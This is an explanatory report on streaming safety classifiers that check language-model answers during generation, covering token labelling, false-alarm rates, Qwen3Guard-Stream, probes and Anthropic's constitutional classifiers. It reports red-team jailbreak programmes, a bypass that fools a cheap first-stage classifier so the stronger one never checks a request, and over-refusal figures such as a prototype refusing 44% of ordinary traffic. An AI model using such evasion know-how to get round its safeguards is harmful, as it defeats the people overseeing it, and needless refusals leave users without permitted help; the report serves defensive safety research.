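Interrupting a language model doesn't make it reconsider, so the main question about stopping an answer early is whether a classifier can accurately recognise a harmful answer from its first few sentences. On common tests, a classifier built for this scores within two or three points of one that processes the whole answer, and it usually flags the harm in the sentence where it begins. But checking every token creates many chances for a false alarm, and results vary widely between tests.

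### Why whole-answer classifiers misjudge fragments

The simplest approach is to rerun a classifier trained on complete answers each time the answer grows. But *FreoStream* (2026) points out that the classifier can't see text the model hasn't written yet. Its scores for unfinished answers may also be unreliable if it was trained only on complete ones.

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained four classifiers on complete answers, then tested each one both on finished answers and on every fragment from the first token onwards. In the second test, the largest classifier flagged an answer once ten fragments had scored at least 0.9. It caught 98% of harmful answers, compared with 92% when it read only the finished text, but it also wrongly flagged 37% of acceptable answers, up from 7%.

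Flagging every reply to a harmful request, without reading the reply, would have worked almost exactly as well as the classifier. By the dataset's counts, this would have caught 99% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 37% of acceptable ones. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the classifier judged early fragments mainly by their subject, which an answer's opening words tend to reveal.

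Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, found a similar problem when they ran whole-answer classifiers at the end of each sentence. Their test set, StreamSafe, includes the reasoning that some models write before their final answer. Three whole-answer classifiers flagged between 45% and 59% of its safe answers at some point, compared with 13% for Qwen3Guard-Stream, a streaming classifier described below. Yet the same three did well on the complete texts, with F1 scores of 92–95%. *F1* combines precision with *recall*, the share of harmful answers that the classifier catches:

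F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

It is high only if both are high. On four other test sets, the three classifiers wrongly flagged 5–26% of safe answers, so the problem seems worst when models reason at length.

Some of these false alarms come from checking many times rather than from reading fragments. *Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) provides cleaner evidence because it compares the same classifier trained with and without fragments. Both versions had an F1 of about 81.5% on complete answers. At a threshold set so that streaming checks would flag at most 5% of safe answers, the version trained only on complete answers caught 19.9% of harmful answers, and the version also trained on 128 positions inside each answer caught 83.5%.

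### Why token labels are hard to get

Most safety datasets have one label for each answer and don't show where the harm begins. Marking that point by hand is expensive, and people often disagree about individual words. The word "mix" is harmless in a bread recipe but may be part of the harm in bomb-making instructions. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, cite low agreement between annotators as a reason to mark whole sentences instead of tokens in one of their tests.

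Precise labels may affect how quickly a classifier catches harmful answers more than whether it catches them. In a single pilot run, Zibakhsh and colleagues trained their classifier without labels marking where the harm began. It still caught 85.0% of harmful answers under the same 5% limit, but typically 25 tokens after the harm started instead of five.

Li and colleagues tried two automatic ways of finding harmful words. One compared a safety-trained model with a version without that training, and marked words to which the two gave very different probabilities. The other asked a model to make an answer harmless by deleting as few words as possible, and marked the deleted words. The researchers checked the results by hand and found neither method reliable.

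They settled on a simpler rule. A language model labels each sentence as harmful or not, and software then marks the content words (such as nouns, verbs and adjectives) in every harmful sentence. In "Find the victim's email address", the marked words would be "find", "victim", "email" and "address". These labels trained a better classifier than those from the other two methods, but they weren't necessarily right. "Address" is hardly harmful in itself, and Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) reports that manual inspection found substantial noise in the labels.

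### The Streaming Content Monitor

Li and colleagues used these labels to build a dataset, FineHarm, and trained a classifier, the Streaming Content Monitor, on it. They started with about 43,600 answers, some from an existing dataset and others newly generated by a model without safety restrictions. They used a vote among three automated moderation tools to label each new answer as harmful or not. They then kept only the harmful answers that had at least one sentence labelled harmful and the acceptable answers that had none.

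This left about 29,000 pairs of requests and answers, with 12,837 harmful answers and 16,245 acceptable ones. If the agreement rule accounts for all the losses, it removed 9% of the harmful answers and 45% of the acceptable ones. The acceptable answers it removed would be those in which the labelling model had marked a sentence as harmful, and these are probably the most likely to cause false alarms. The test set came from the same filtered data, so it may understate how often false alarms would occur in practice.

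The monitor is a language model whose usual output, the next word, the researchers replaced with two scorers. The *token scorer* estimates from the request and the text so far whether the latest token is harmful. The *holistic scorer* works only during training, when it judges the complete answer. Training adjusts the monitor to reduce a combined measure of error, or *loss*:

L = α × L_tok + (1 − α) × L_hol + β × L_logic.

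L_tok measures the token scorer's errors, L_hol measures the holistic scorer's errors, and α and β set how much each part counts. L_logic links the two scorers. If c_hol is the holistic score and c_max is the highest score of any token, then

L_logic = −log(1 − c_hol + c_hol × c_max).

If the holistic scorer is 90% sure that an answer is harmful but the highest token score is 0.1, the expression in brackets is 0.19 and the loss is about 1.66. If the highest token score is 0.9 instead, the loss falls to about 0.09. This trains the monitor to find at least one harmful token in a harmful answer. The formula doesn't penalise the opposite mistake, scoring a token as harmful in an acceptable answer, but L_tok does, because every token there is labelled harmless.

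After training, the researchers remove the holistic scorer. The token scorer scores each token as the model writes the answer, and the monitor stops the answer when *k* tokens have scored above a threshold. In the main tests, *k* was four.

Li and colleagues report *macro F1*, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and acceptable answers. The monitor scored between 95.6% and 97.9%, depending on its size. Flagging every reply to a harmful request would score about 78%, so the monitor clearly learned something from the answers. The largest version did better than a whole-answer classifier of the same size (97.5% against 92.8%), but a smaller whole-answer classifier reached 98.2%. This suggests that the gap came from poor training of the large classifier rather than any benefit from reading less.

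The monitor read an average of 18% of an answer before stopping it. This average must cover only stopped answers, since the monitor has to read acceptable answers to the end. It stopped about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of their tokens and more than 80% within the first 30%.

A developer can raise *k* to reduce false alarms, but the monitor will then miss more harmful answers. As *k* rose from one to ten, precision (the share of flagged answers that were harmful) rose from about 84% to 98%, while recall (the share of harmful answers that were flagged) fell from about 99% to 91%. Given the mix of answers in FineHarm, these figures imply that the share of acceptable answers wrongly flagged fell from about 15% to 1.5%. A higher *k* also lets the user see more of a harmful answer before it stops, unless the application holds the text back.

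### Qwen3Guard-Stream

In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3Guard in two versions, one that classifies complete text and one that classifies an answer token by token as it is generated. The streaming version has two classification heads, which are small output layers on top of a shared language model. One checks the full request, so an application can refuse before the model writes anything, and the other checks each token of the answer. Both heads also identify the type of harm, such as violence or self-harm.

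Each head labels content "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial". The last label is for content that some services would allow and others wouldn't. To find examples of such content, the team trained one group of classifiers on data with extra safe examples and another on data with extra unsafe ones, which made one group more permissive than the other. When the two groups labelled a text differently, the team marked it "controversial". A developer can treat such content as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode).

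For token labels, Zhao and colleagues started with answers already known to be unsafe or controversial and looked for the point where each one turned:

1. They cut the answer off after each token and had several language models continue it.
2. The whole-answer version of Qwen3Guard judged the completed texts. A token became a candidate if at least 85% of them were unsafe or controversial.
3. Another large model read only the text up to that token and judged whether it was already unsafe.
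4. The first token that met both conditions marked the turning point, and every later token got the answer's original label.

The third step is necessary because harmless text can lead to harmful text. If a user asks for bomb-making instructions and the model begins "Sure, here are the steps", most continuations may be unsafe, even though the opening itself contains no instructions.

The streaming version of Qwen3Guard flags an answer only after two unsafe or controversial tokens in a row. For the largest model, its F1 on English answers was 81.1%, against 83.9% for the whole-answer version. The gap was about two points in Chinese and across a wider set of languages. These figures use whichever of the two modes scored better on each test, so a developer who must choose one in advance should expect slightly lower scores. They also measure F1 for unsafe answers only and come from different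 test sets than the Streaming Content Monitor's results, so they don't show that Qwen3Guard is less accurate.

To measure delay, annotators marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence in each of 813 answers. The streaming version raised its first alarm within that sentence in nearly 86% of cases. Answers that included the model's reasoning were harder, and the streaming version detected the problem within 128 tokens in about 67% of them.

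The whole-answer version normally judges an answer only after the last token. A developer could run it repeatedly on the growing text, but each check would normally start again from the beginning, so checking a 1,000-token answer every 32 tokens would mean reading about 17,000 tokens in total. Yu and colleagues ran both versions after every sentence of the answers in StreamSafe. The whole-answer version flagged unsafe answers earlier, after an average of 2.8 sentences compared with 3.8 for the streaming version, but it also flagged 45% of safe answers, compared with 13%.

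### Doing without token labels

A classifier that judges complete answers well must detect signs of harm while processing them, even if its developers only use its final verdict. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to extract those signs directly, using a *sparse autoencoder*. A language model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers that are hard to interpret. The autoencoder translates this list into a much longer one, whose entries are called *features*. Most features are zero, and many of the others correspond to recognisable concepts.

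The researchers run complete safe and unsafe examples through the whole-answer version of Qwen3Guard and record each feature's highest value in each example. They then score each feature by how well it separates the two groups:

s = (average in unsafe examples − average in safe examples) / (sum of the two standard deviations).

If a feature averages 4 in unsafe examples and 1 in safe ones, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, its score is (4 − 1) / (1 + 0.5) = 2. NExT-Guard keeps the highest-scoring features, typically 32. As the model writes, it multiplies each feature's current value by its score, adds the results and stops the answer if the total exceeds a threshold. The method needs only one label per example. Fang and colleagues call it training-free because public autoencoders exist for some models, but those autoencoders had to be trained.

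NExT-Guard reports an average F1 of 84.3% on answers, compared with 77.0% for the best other streaming classifier, a version of Qwen3Guard-Stream. The lead comes almost entirely from one of the three test sets, SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard scored 88.8% and the other classifier 63.7%. Averaged over the other two sets, NExT-Guard was slightly behind (82.1% against 83.7%). On SafeRLHF, it also scored more than 25 points higher than the classifier whose internal signals it reads. One possible reason is that the researchers chose features using examples from public safety benchmarks. If these included SafeRLHF, the features may reflect how that dataset labels harm.

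Other developers keep token-by-token training but derive the targets from whole-answer labels. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) refines these targets gradually during training. SingProbe, which uses the answering model's internal activations, gives more weight in training to tokens that already score as risky. This stops the classifier from learning that the harmless opening of a harmful answer is harmful, and in safe answers it concentrates training on the tokens most likely to cause a false alarm.

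### Reacting to harm or predicting it

Fang and colleagues also compared when the classifiers first raised an alarm, using 300 answers in which people had marked the explicitly harmful words. Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor tended to raise it before those words appeared. The positions of NExT-Guard's first alarms had roughly the same distribution as the positions where the marked words began. This doesn't establish that its alarms were well timed in individual answers, because the distributions can match even if the alarm comes too early in some answers and too late in others.

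This result can be consistent with the finding that 86% of Qwen3Guard-Stream's alarms fell in the right sentence, because the Qwen team counted an alarm anywhere in the first unsafe sentence as correct. If the classifier reacts to the third word of a sentence and the harmful phrase starts at the tenth, the alarm is correct by that measure but premature by the other.

*Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes a classifier designed to forecast whether an unfinished answer is likely to become harmful. An alarm raised before any harmful text appears can therefore be correct, and stopping the answer at that point keeps the user from seeing the harmful part. But if the classifier is only reacting to a suspicious word, it cuts off an acceptable answer.

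*SingProbe Technical Report* tests how well such forecasts work. The team took 500 requests, each with a safe opening passage of an answer, recorded the classifier's score at the end of each passage, and had a model continue each one eight times. Another classifier judged the continuations. About 2% became unsafe in the lowest-scoring group, compared with 43% in the highest-scoring group. The score therefore predicted harm quite well, but even in the highest-scoring group, stopping every answer at that point would have blocked more safe continuations than unsafe ones.

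### A thousand chances to be wrong

A full-response check can wrongly flag an acceptable answer only once, while a streaming classifier gets a new chance with every token. If the chance of a false alarm is *p* for each token and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in *n* tokens is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a classifier has a 1 in 10,000 chance of raising a false alarm on each token, a 1,000-token answer has about a 9.5% chance of triggering at least one. To bring this down to 1%, the classifier would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 per token.

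Requiring more than one alarm helps a great deal under these assumptions. The chance of two or more alarms anywhere in the answer is

1 − (1 − p)^n − n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1),

or about 0.5%. If the two alarms have to be next to each other, as in Qwen3Guard-Stream, it is only about 1 in 100,000. But a fixed number of alarms gives less protection as answers get longer. Over 10,000 tokens, which a model might produce when it reasons at length, the chance of at least two alarms anywhere would be about 26%.

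In practice, errors aren't independent, because neighbouring tokens share almost all of their context. An answer about safe doses of a painkiller may trigger several false alarms in a row, while one about gardening triggers none. Suppose false alarms still affect 1 in 10,000 tokens on average but always come in runs of ten. Only about 1% of 1,000-token answers would then contain any, compared with 9.5% if the errors were independent. But requiring two alarms would barely reduce that 1%, since almost every affected answer would have at least ten.

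The Streaming Content Monitor's errors cluster strongly. With *k* set to one, it wrongly flagged about 15% of acceptable answers, by the estimate above. If these false alarms had been independent, as the formula assumes, requiring two would have reduced this to about 1%, and requiring ten to less than one in a trillion. Requiring ten actually reduced it only to about 1.5%.

A classifier can also check the answer less often. SentGuard, built by Yu and colleagues, makes one decision per sentence and holds each sentence back until it passes. A 1,000-token answer might have 50 sentences, so the classifier has far fewer chances to be wrong than if it checked every token, but the user has to wait for the first sentence. Across five test sets, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and flagged 7.4% of safe ones.

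Developers can avoid assuming independence by measuring the share of safe answers that trigger any alarm. Zibakhsh and colleagues did this for the smallest version of Qwen3Guard-Stream, using its developers' 813 answers. With a threshold set to flag at most 5% of safe answers, it caught 84.7% of unsafe ones, typically within seven tokens of where the harm began. With a limit of 1%, it caught 61.0%, and the typical delay rose to 17 tokens. On safe answers from a different source, the same thresholds exceeded these limits, flagging 8.6% and 1.9%.

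### Do the newer classifiers do better?

Several later papers report high detection rates, but not always with the corresponding false-alarm rate. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a classifier that interrupted 95% of harmful answers when it received them one sentence at a time. Its developers set the detection threshold to catch harm early rather than to limit false alarms, so the 95% isn't comparable with the 61.0% above.

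*PGuard* (2026) reports that 86.3% of the harmful answers its classifier detected triggered an alarm within the first 10% of their tokens, a figure that excludes the harmful answers it missed. According to *SingProbe Technical Report*, most harmful answers in existing datasets turn harmful near the start, so a classifier can seem fast by reacting to the request or to a few early words.

Ant Group built SingStreamBench from 210 manually checked examples. Some contain a long, safe introduction before the harm begins. Others pair a harmful request with a polite refusal, which shouldn't be flagged. The team measured how often each model gave a harmful token a higher score than a harmless one, where 50% would be chance. The largest Qwen3Guard-Stream model scored 95% on FineHarm but only 87% on SingStreamBench. SingProbe scored 95–96% on both.

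Zibakhsh and colleagues tested both classifiers against their own, ToRA, and got a less flattering result for SingProbe:

| Classifier | Unsafe answers caught on the Qwen team's test, with a 5% false-alarm limit | Separation of safe and unsafe answers on SingStreamBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 84.7% | 94.5% |
| SingProbe | 71.8% | 98.6% |
| ToRA | 83.6% | 92.8% |

The second column of results shows how often an unsafe answer scored higher than a safe one. Qwen3Guard-Stream did best on the Qwen team's test, and SingProbe on Ant Group's. Zibakhsh and colleagues note that the same language model marked where harm begins in SingStreamBench and labelled SingProbe's training data. But ToRA has a similar advantage on the Qwen team's test, because it learned where harm begins from Qwen3Guard-Stream.

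ToRA's clearest advantage is how little it slows generation. It shares most of its computation with the model that writes the answer, so it added 3.5% to the time per token on a single graphics card, while running Qwen3Guard-Stream beside a model of the same size added 86%.

### Labels from other models, answers from other settings

Automated classifiers and language models supplied most of the labels in these studies. If they all miss a certain kind of harm, a new classifier can miss it too and still get a perfect score. It may also lose points for correctly passing harmless text that the labeling models all flag because of a certain word.

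Benchmarks with the same name can also differ. In strict mode, the largest Qwen3Guard model that judges complete answers has an F1 of 70.5% on SafeRLHF in its developers' report and about 90% in Ant Group's. The two teams seem to have used different versions of the benchmark or different labels. This 20-point gap is far larger than most differences between classifiers, so comparing scores across papers can be very misleading.

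Most of the tests also replay existing answers. Ant Group ran a more realistic test, in which a model wrote new answers to requests from three safety benchmarks. Qwen3Guard-Stream classified 97% of the answers correctly, but its average F1 was only 52%. Most of the answers were safe, so a few errors had a large effect on F1. Three other classifiers set the reference labels by majority vote, so some of the apparent errors may have been theirs.

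The largest Qwen3Guard-Stream wrongly flagged between 4% and 15% of safe answers in four of Yu and colleagues' test sets, which contain many sensitive topics. In Ant Group's tests on mathematics, programming and general questions, it flagged about 0.06% of answers. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 answers is harmful and the classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones. If it wrongly flags 5% of safe answers, about 2% of the answers it flags are harmful. If it wrongly flags 0.06%, about 60% are. A developer can't tell from these benchmarks which figure is closer to what would happen in ordinary use.

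## What have deployed systems gained by checking answers during generation?

The most detailed public results come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In one of its tests, checking answers as well as requests cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 2% to 0.5%. A newer version of its checking system, described in January 2026, adds about 1% to the cost of running a model. But these are Anthropic's own tests, and testers found too few serious failures to rank its systems reliably.

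### Showing the text before or after the check

A developer can hold an entire answer until the filter has checked it, release it in checked chunks, or show it immediately and withdraw it if the filter flags it. Suppose a model writes an 800-token answer at 50 tokens a second, which takes 16 seconds. Each check takes 0.2 seconds, and the harmful part begins after 300 tokens.

| Display | Wait for the first words | Harmful text on screen before the filter acts |
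|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer | 16.2 seconds | None |
| Release checked chunks of 50 tokens | 1.2 seconds | None, if the filter flags the first harmful chunk |
| Show at once, check every 50 tokens | Almost none | 60 tokens |
| Show at once, check only at the end | Almost none | 500 tokens |

Checking the answer in 50-token chunks delays its start by little more than a second, and the complete answer arrives no later than if the developer had held all of it. People read far more slowly than 50 tokens a second, so they would hardly notice the checks after the first chunk. The risk is that the harm becomes clear only in a later chunk, and each harmful chunk that the filter passes shows the user another 50 tokens.

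Withdrawing text helps people who don't want to see it, such as someone who receives a cruel or disturbing answer by accident. It does little to stop someone who asked for dangerous instructions, because they can copy the text as it appears, and a program that requests answers automatically will already have saved it.

By default, Amazon and Microsoft both check each chunk of text before releasing it. Microsoft also lets any customer choose an asynchronous filter, which shows text without waiting for the check, and guarantees that the filter will flag a violation within about 1,000 characters. At roughly four characters per token, that is 250 tokens, or five seconds in the example above. According to AWS, Amazon's asynchronous mode can't mask sensitive information, presumably because the user has already received it by the time the filter finds it.

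### Anthropic's first classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that learn from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explaining high-school chemistry but forbid helping to purify restricted chemicals. A language model writes thousands of examples of allowed and forbidden requests and answers, software varies them by translating and paraphrasing, and the filters train on the results. To cover a new danger, developers can rewrite the rules and generate new examples.

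The system had two classifiers. One checked the request, and the other, a streaming classifier, estimated at every token whether the complete answer would be harmful.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They spent an estimated 4,700 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so it was far too strict to use.

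One report seemed to succeed on all ten questions until the researchers found a bug in the software that was supposed to stop the answer. The classifier had raised a flag as intended, but the bug let up to 128 more tokens through, which is about two and a half seconds of text at 50 tokens a second.

The researchers then built a more practical version, which covered only chemical weapons, and tested it with automated attacks. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, which is about 19 more refusals. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

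The low refusal rate and the thousands of hours of human testing therefore come from different systems. The low rate also depends on the narrow subject. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, they estimated a false-positive rate of about 1.74% of production traffic, more than four times as high.

In a smaller comparison, the researchers took a tenth of the requests that people had used against the prototype and tried them on several versions of the system. With only the model's own safety training, 14% succeeded. Adding the classifier for requests reduced this to 2%, and also adding the one for answers reduced it to 0.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from checking requests before the model began to answer, and checking answers during generation stopped three quarters of the remaining attacks. These figures don't show that checking answers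 matters less than checking requests, because the classifier for answers might have caught many of the same attacks by itself.

### Judging the answer together with the request

Each of the two classifiers processed only half of the conversation. An answer such as "Use twice as much, and keep it away from light" could be about plant food or a poison, and only the request would show which. Further testing showed that people could exploit this.

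In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two separate classifiers with a single *exchange classifier*. It scores the request, then scores the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it, taking the request into account each time. This used about 50% more compute because a larger model now checked the answers.

The researchers again paid people to attack both designs, this time with eight questions. They counted a serious failure when a single approach drew answers to more than five of the eight that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Testers found 13 such failures in 695,000 queries against the separate classifiers (18.7 per million) and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier (8.8 per million).

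These counts are too small to settle the matter. At the older design's rate, testers would have found about four failures in 226,000 queries, and finding two instead could easily be luck. The plausible range is 10 to 32 failures per million for the separate classifiers and 1 to 32 for the exchange classifier. If the two designs were equally secure, chance alone would favour the exchange classifier by at least this much about a quarter of the time. (These calculations are not in the paper, and they assume that failures occur independently.)

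The designs also protected different models, with the separate classifiers on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the exchange classifier on Claude Opus 4. The researchers doubt that this made much difference, because earlier tests suggested that a system's security depends mainly on its classifiers. Still, if Opus 4 was better at refusing dangerous requests by itself, some of the security attributed to the exchange classifier would have come from the model.

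### A first stage that escalates instead of refusing

Running a large classifier on every conversation wastes compute because almost all of them are harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore first checked every exchange with a classifier that uses less compute, and passed suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. About 10% of traffic went to the second stage. The whole system used less than a fifth as much compute as the single exchange classifier, although much of the saving came from a newer, more efficient second-stage model.

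The system can tolerate far more errors from the first stage because that stage doesn't refuse anything itself. In the final version, the first stage escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. The second stage cleared about 109 exchanges for every one it confirmed as harmful. If the first stage had refused everything it escalated, it would have blocked about one exchange in 18.

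This arrangement is vulnerable because the second stage never checks what the first one lets through. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that an attacker can bypass the stronger classifier by making the weaker one confident that a request is safe. Adding a weaker first stage to save compute could therefore make a system less secure even if its accuracy on ordinary tests doesn't drop.

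### Using the model's own activations

In the final version, the first stage is a *linear probe* rather than a separate language model. The probe takes the answering model's *activations*, the internal numbers that represent each token, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for harm. Since the model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an open model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training). A probe for this model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

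A probe can also score text as the model produces it, whereas a separate classifier has to process each new piece first. Using a probe therefore shortens the time a developer has to hold text back.

One odd token could still produce a high score by accident, so the researchers train the probe on the average over 16 tokens:

average score at token t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16.

Here z is the probe's score for one token, on a scale where 0 means a 50% chance of harm and higher scores mean a greater chance. Suppose 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 10. The token scoring 10 would look almost certainly harmful by itself, but the average for all 16 is −50/16, or about −3.1, which corresponds to a 4% chance of harm. If all 16 tokens score 2, the average is also 2, which corresponds to an 88% chance, and the probe would probably escalate the exchange.

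In live use, the system instead keeps a moving average, which blends each new score with the previous average and requires storing only one number. At 50 tokens a second, a 16-token window fills in about a third of a second, so the smoothing needn't add much delay. The researchers found that longer windows worked less well. Averaging also smooths out only isolated spikes, not runs of errors like those of the Streaming Content Monitor.

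When the probe escalates an exchange, the system combines its score with that of the larger classifier:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

If the probe's score is 3 and the classifier's is −5, the combined score is −0.6, or about a 35% chance of harm. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier rounds of testing, the probe almost matched the larger classifier, and the two together did clearly better than either alone. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The testers had also written those attacks for other systems, so they hadn't had a chance to look for the probe's weaknesses.

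In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google has since put such probes into its Gemini models. Their best system relies on the probe when its score is very high or very low and sends the remaining cases, about 8% of the total, to a language model. It made fewer errors than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

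The experiments covered only requests, so they support using a first stage that uses little compute, but not checking during generation. They also show that a simple average can miss a short harmful passage in a very long text, because the passage has little effect on the mean. The researchers therefore built probes that respond to the highest-scoring token or short stretch. Anthropic's rolling window also avoids this problem. Neither approach makes a probe secure against a determined attacker. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

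### From 0.38% to 0.05%

Anthropic tested the final system for a month, from December 2025 to January 2026, in a *shadow deployment*, in which the classifiers scored real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking any. They flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports this as an 87% drop from the earlier rate of 0.38%.

The comparison flatters the new design. The 0.38% was an increase in refusals among 5,000 conversations with a different model, under rules that covered only chemical weapons. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design, with broader rules and a stricter limit on refusals, it refused only 0.073% of traffic. The following table compares the four systems in their paper, with plausible ranges for the failure rates added:

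| System | Cost compared with separate classifiers | Production traffic refused | Serious failures found | Failures per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 | 18.7 (10.0–32.0) |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1–32.0) |
| Two-stage system | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9–20.5) |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1–28.1) |

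On this basis, the final system refuses about a third less than the older design, but somewhat more than the two systems between them. Most of the fall from 0.38% happened before any change in design, probably because of better training data and different thresholds.

The saving in computing power is much clearer. The final system needs 3.5% of the computing power of the separate classifiers. If those classifiers added about 24% to the computation needed to run the model, as the 2025 version did, the final system would add about 0.8%, close to Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1%.

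Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries that the system refused, rightly or wrongly.

### How many failures remain?

All three newer systems judge the answer together with the request. Together they had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in this direction, only about 4% or 5% of the time. This is better evidence for the newer approach than comparing 13 failures with 2, but the systems used different underlying models, so the improvement may not all come from the exchange classifier.

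Anthropic also changed the tests for the last two systems, replacing four of the eight questions, giving testers examples of what it was looking for and raising the top reward to $35,000. These changes should have made failures easier to find, so the newer systems may be better than their rates suggest. But the rates count failures per query, so a tester who sends hundreds of slight variations on an unsuccessful request lowers the rate without making the system any safer.

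Nobody in the testing programme found an approach that worked on all eight questions against the final system, despite an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts. The one serious failure took 30 hours to find. But experts outside the programme had got past the two-stage system on a wide range of questions, using some automated tools and a great deal of effort. Classifiers of this kind make misuse slower and harder, but skilled people can still sometimes get through.

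The authors all worked at Anthropic, although Cunningham and colleagues published their results at ICLR, a peer-reviewed conference. Outsiders would find it hard to repeat the tests because the classifiers, questions and traffic are all private.

### Harmless answers to harmful-looking requests

Checking answers during generation can avoid some unnecessary refusals if many alarming requests lead to harmless answers. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (October 2026), Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues measured how often this happens by giving 6,000 prompts to seven open models and asking another language model whether each answer went along with a malicious request. About 53% of the prompts were labeled "malicious" in their original datasets, but at least 93% of the answers to those prompts were safe. Only 509 prompts got a harmful answer from at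 least one model, and only 18 got one from all seven.

A filter that refused every prompt labeled malicious would therefore have blocked mostly safe exchanges. It's less clear how much help users would have lost, because the researchers counted the model's refusals as safe answers, and blocking a request the model would have refused anyway takes no help away from the user. They didn't measure how many of the safe answers were useful.

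The "malicious" label also covers two kinds of prompt. By the paper's counts, only 520 of the 3,178 were plainly harmful instructions. The others were *prompt injections*, which try to make a model ignore its existing instructions and may not ask for anything dangerous. If every harmful answer in the study had come from the 520 harmful instructions, about 42% of the answers to them would have been harmful. The true figure is probably lower, but the 93% figure is weak evidence of how models respond to openly dangerous requests.

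The study also tested how much of an answer a classifier needs. The best of the five classifiers, a version of Llama Guard that the researchers had trained further, was almost useless when given only the prompt. When given the full answer, it caught 88% of harmful answers, and 75% of the answers it flagged were harmful. With only the first 30% of the answer, the five classifiers reached about 85–95% of their final scores on a measure that combines precision and recall across all thresholds.

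In an 800-token answer, 30% is 240 tokens, which take nearly five seconds to generate. A developer could hold back that much text until the first check, as Mishra and colleagues suggest, but the pause would be noticeable. A live system also can't schedule a check at 30%, because the length of an answer isn't known until it is finished. It would have to check after a fixed number of tokens, which might be most of a short answer but only the introduction of a long one.

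Mishra and colleagues didn't run a complete system that stops answers, so their results don't show how many safe answers such a system would interrupt, or how much harmful text users would see before it stopped an answer. The models were also fairly small, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and each conversation had only one request. Larger models with more safety training might give fewer harmful answers, but the harmful ones could be more useful to someone planning an attack.

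### What happens after a flag

Stopping an answer is simplest, but a system can also repair it. Filters that hold text back can mask a phone number and release the rest. Mishra and colleagues also mention CARE, a research system that detects unsafe text with Qwen3Guard-Stream, goes back to an earlier point and steers the model towards a different continuation. If it discarded the last 50 tokens of an answer, the model would need about a second to replace them. Going back works smoothly only when the user hasn't seen the discarded text, so a developer who wants to rewrite answers has to accept some delay at the start.

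Anthropic's current models often pass the request to another model instead. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a flag on Claude Fable 5.2 can send the request to a less capable Opus model, which starts again in the same conversation. Opus 5 handles questions about biology, chemistry and the development of advanced AI models, and the older Opus 4.8 handles those about offensive hacking. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model wrote the answer. The Opus models have their own safeguards and may also block the request.

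The system blocks attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning outright, without giving a second answer. Users can turn off automatic switching. A flag then pauses the conversation until they edit the message or choose another model. For developers who build on Anthropic's models, switching is off unless they configure it.

Claude Opus 5.5 works similarly. It passes flagged biology requests to Opus 5 and higher-risk hacking requests to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. For both Fable and Opus, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a conversation can switch models because of something the user didn't write.

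A rewritten answer still comes from the more capable model, so if the filter misses something, the user gets that model's full expertise. Handing the request to a less capable model reduces this risk because that model has less dangerous knowledge to reveal. It can still help with innocent questions, so a false alarm does less harm and the developer can set a lower threshold for handing requests over. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked and later cut the number of biology handovers by about 85%.

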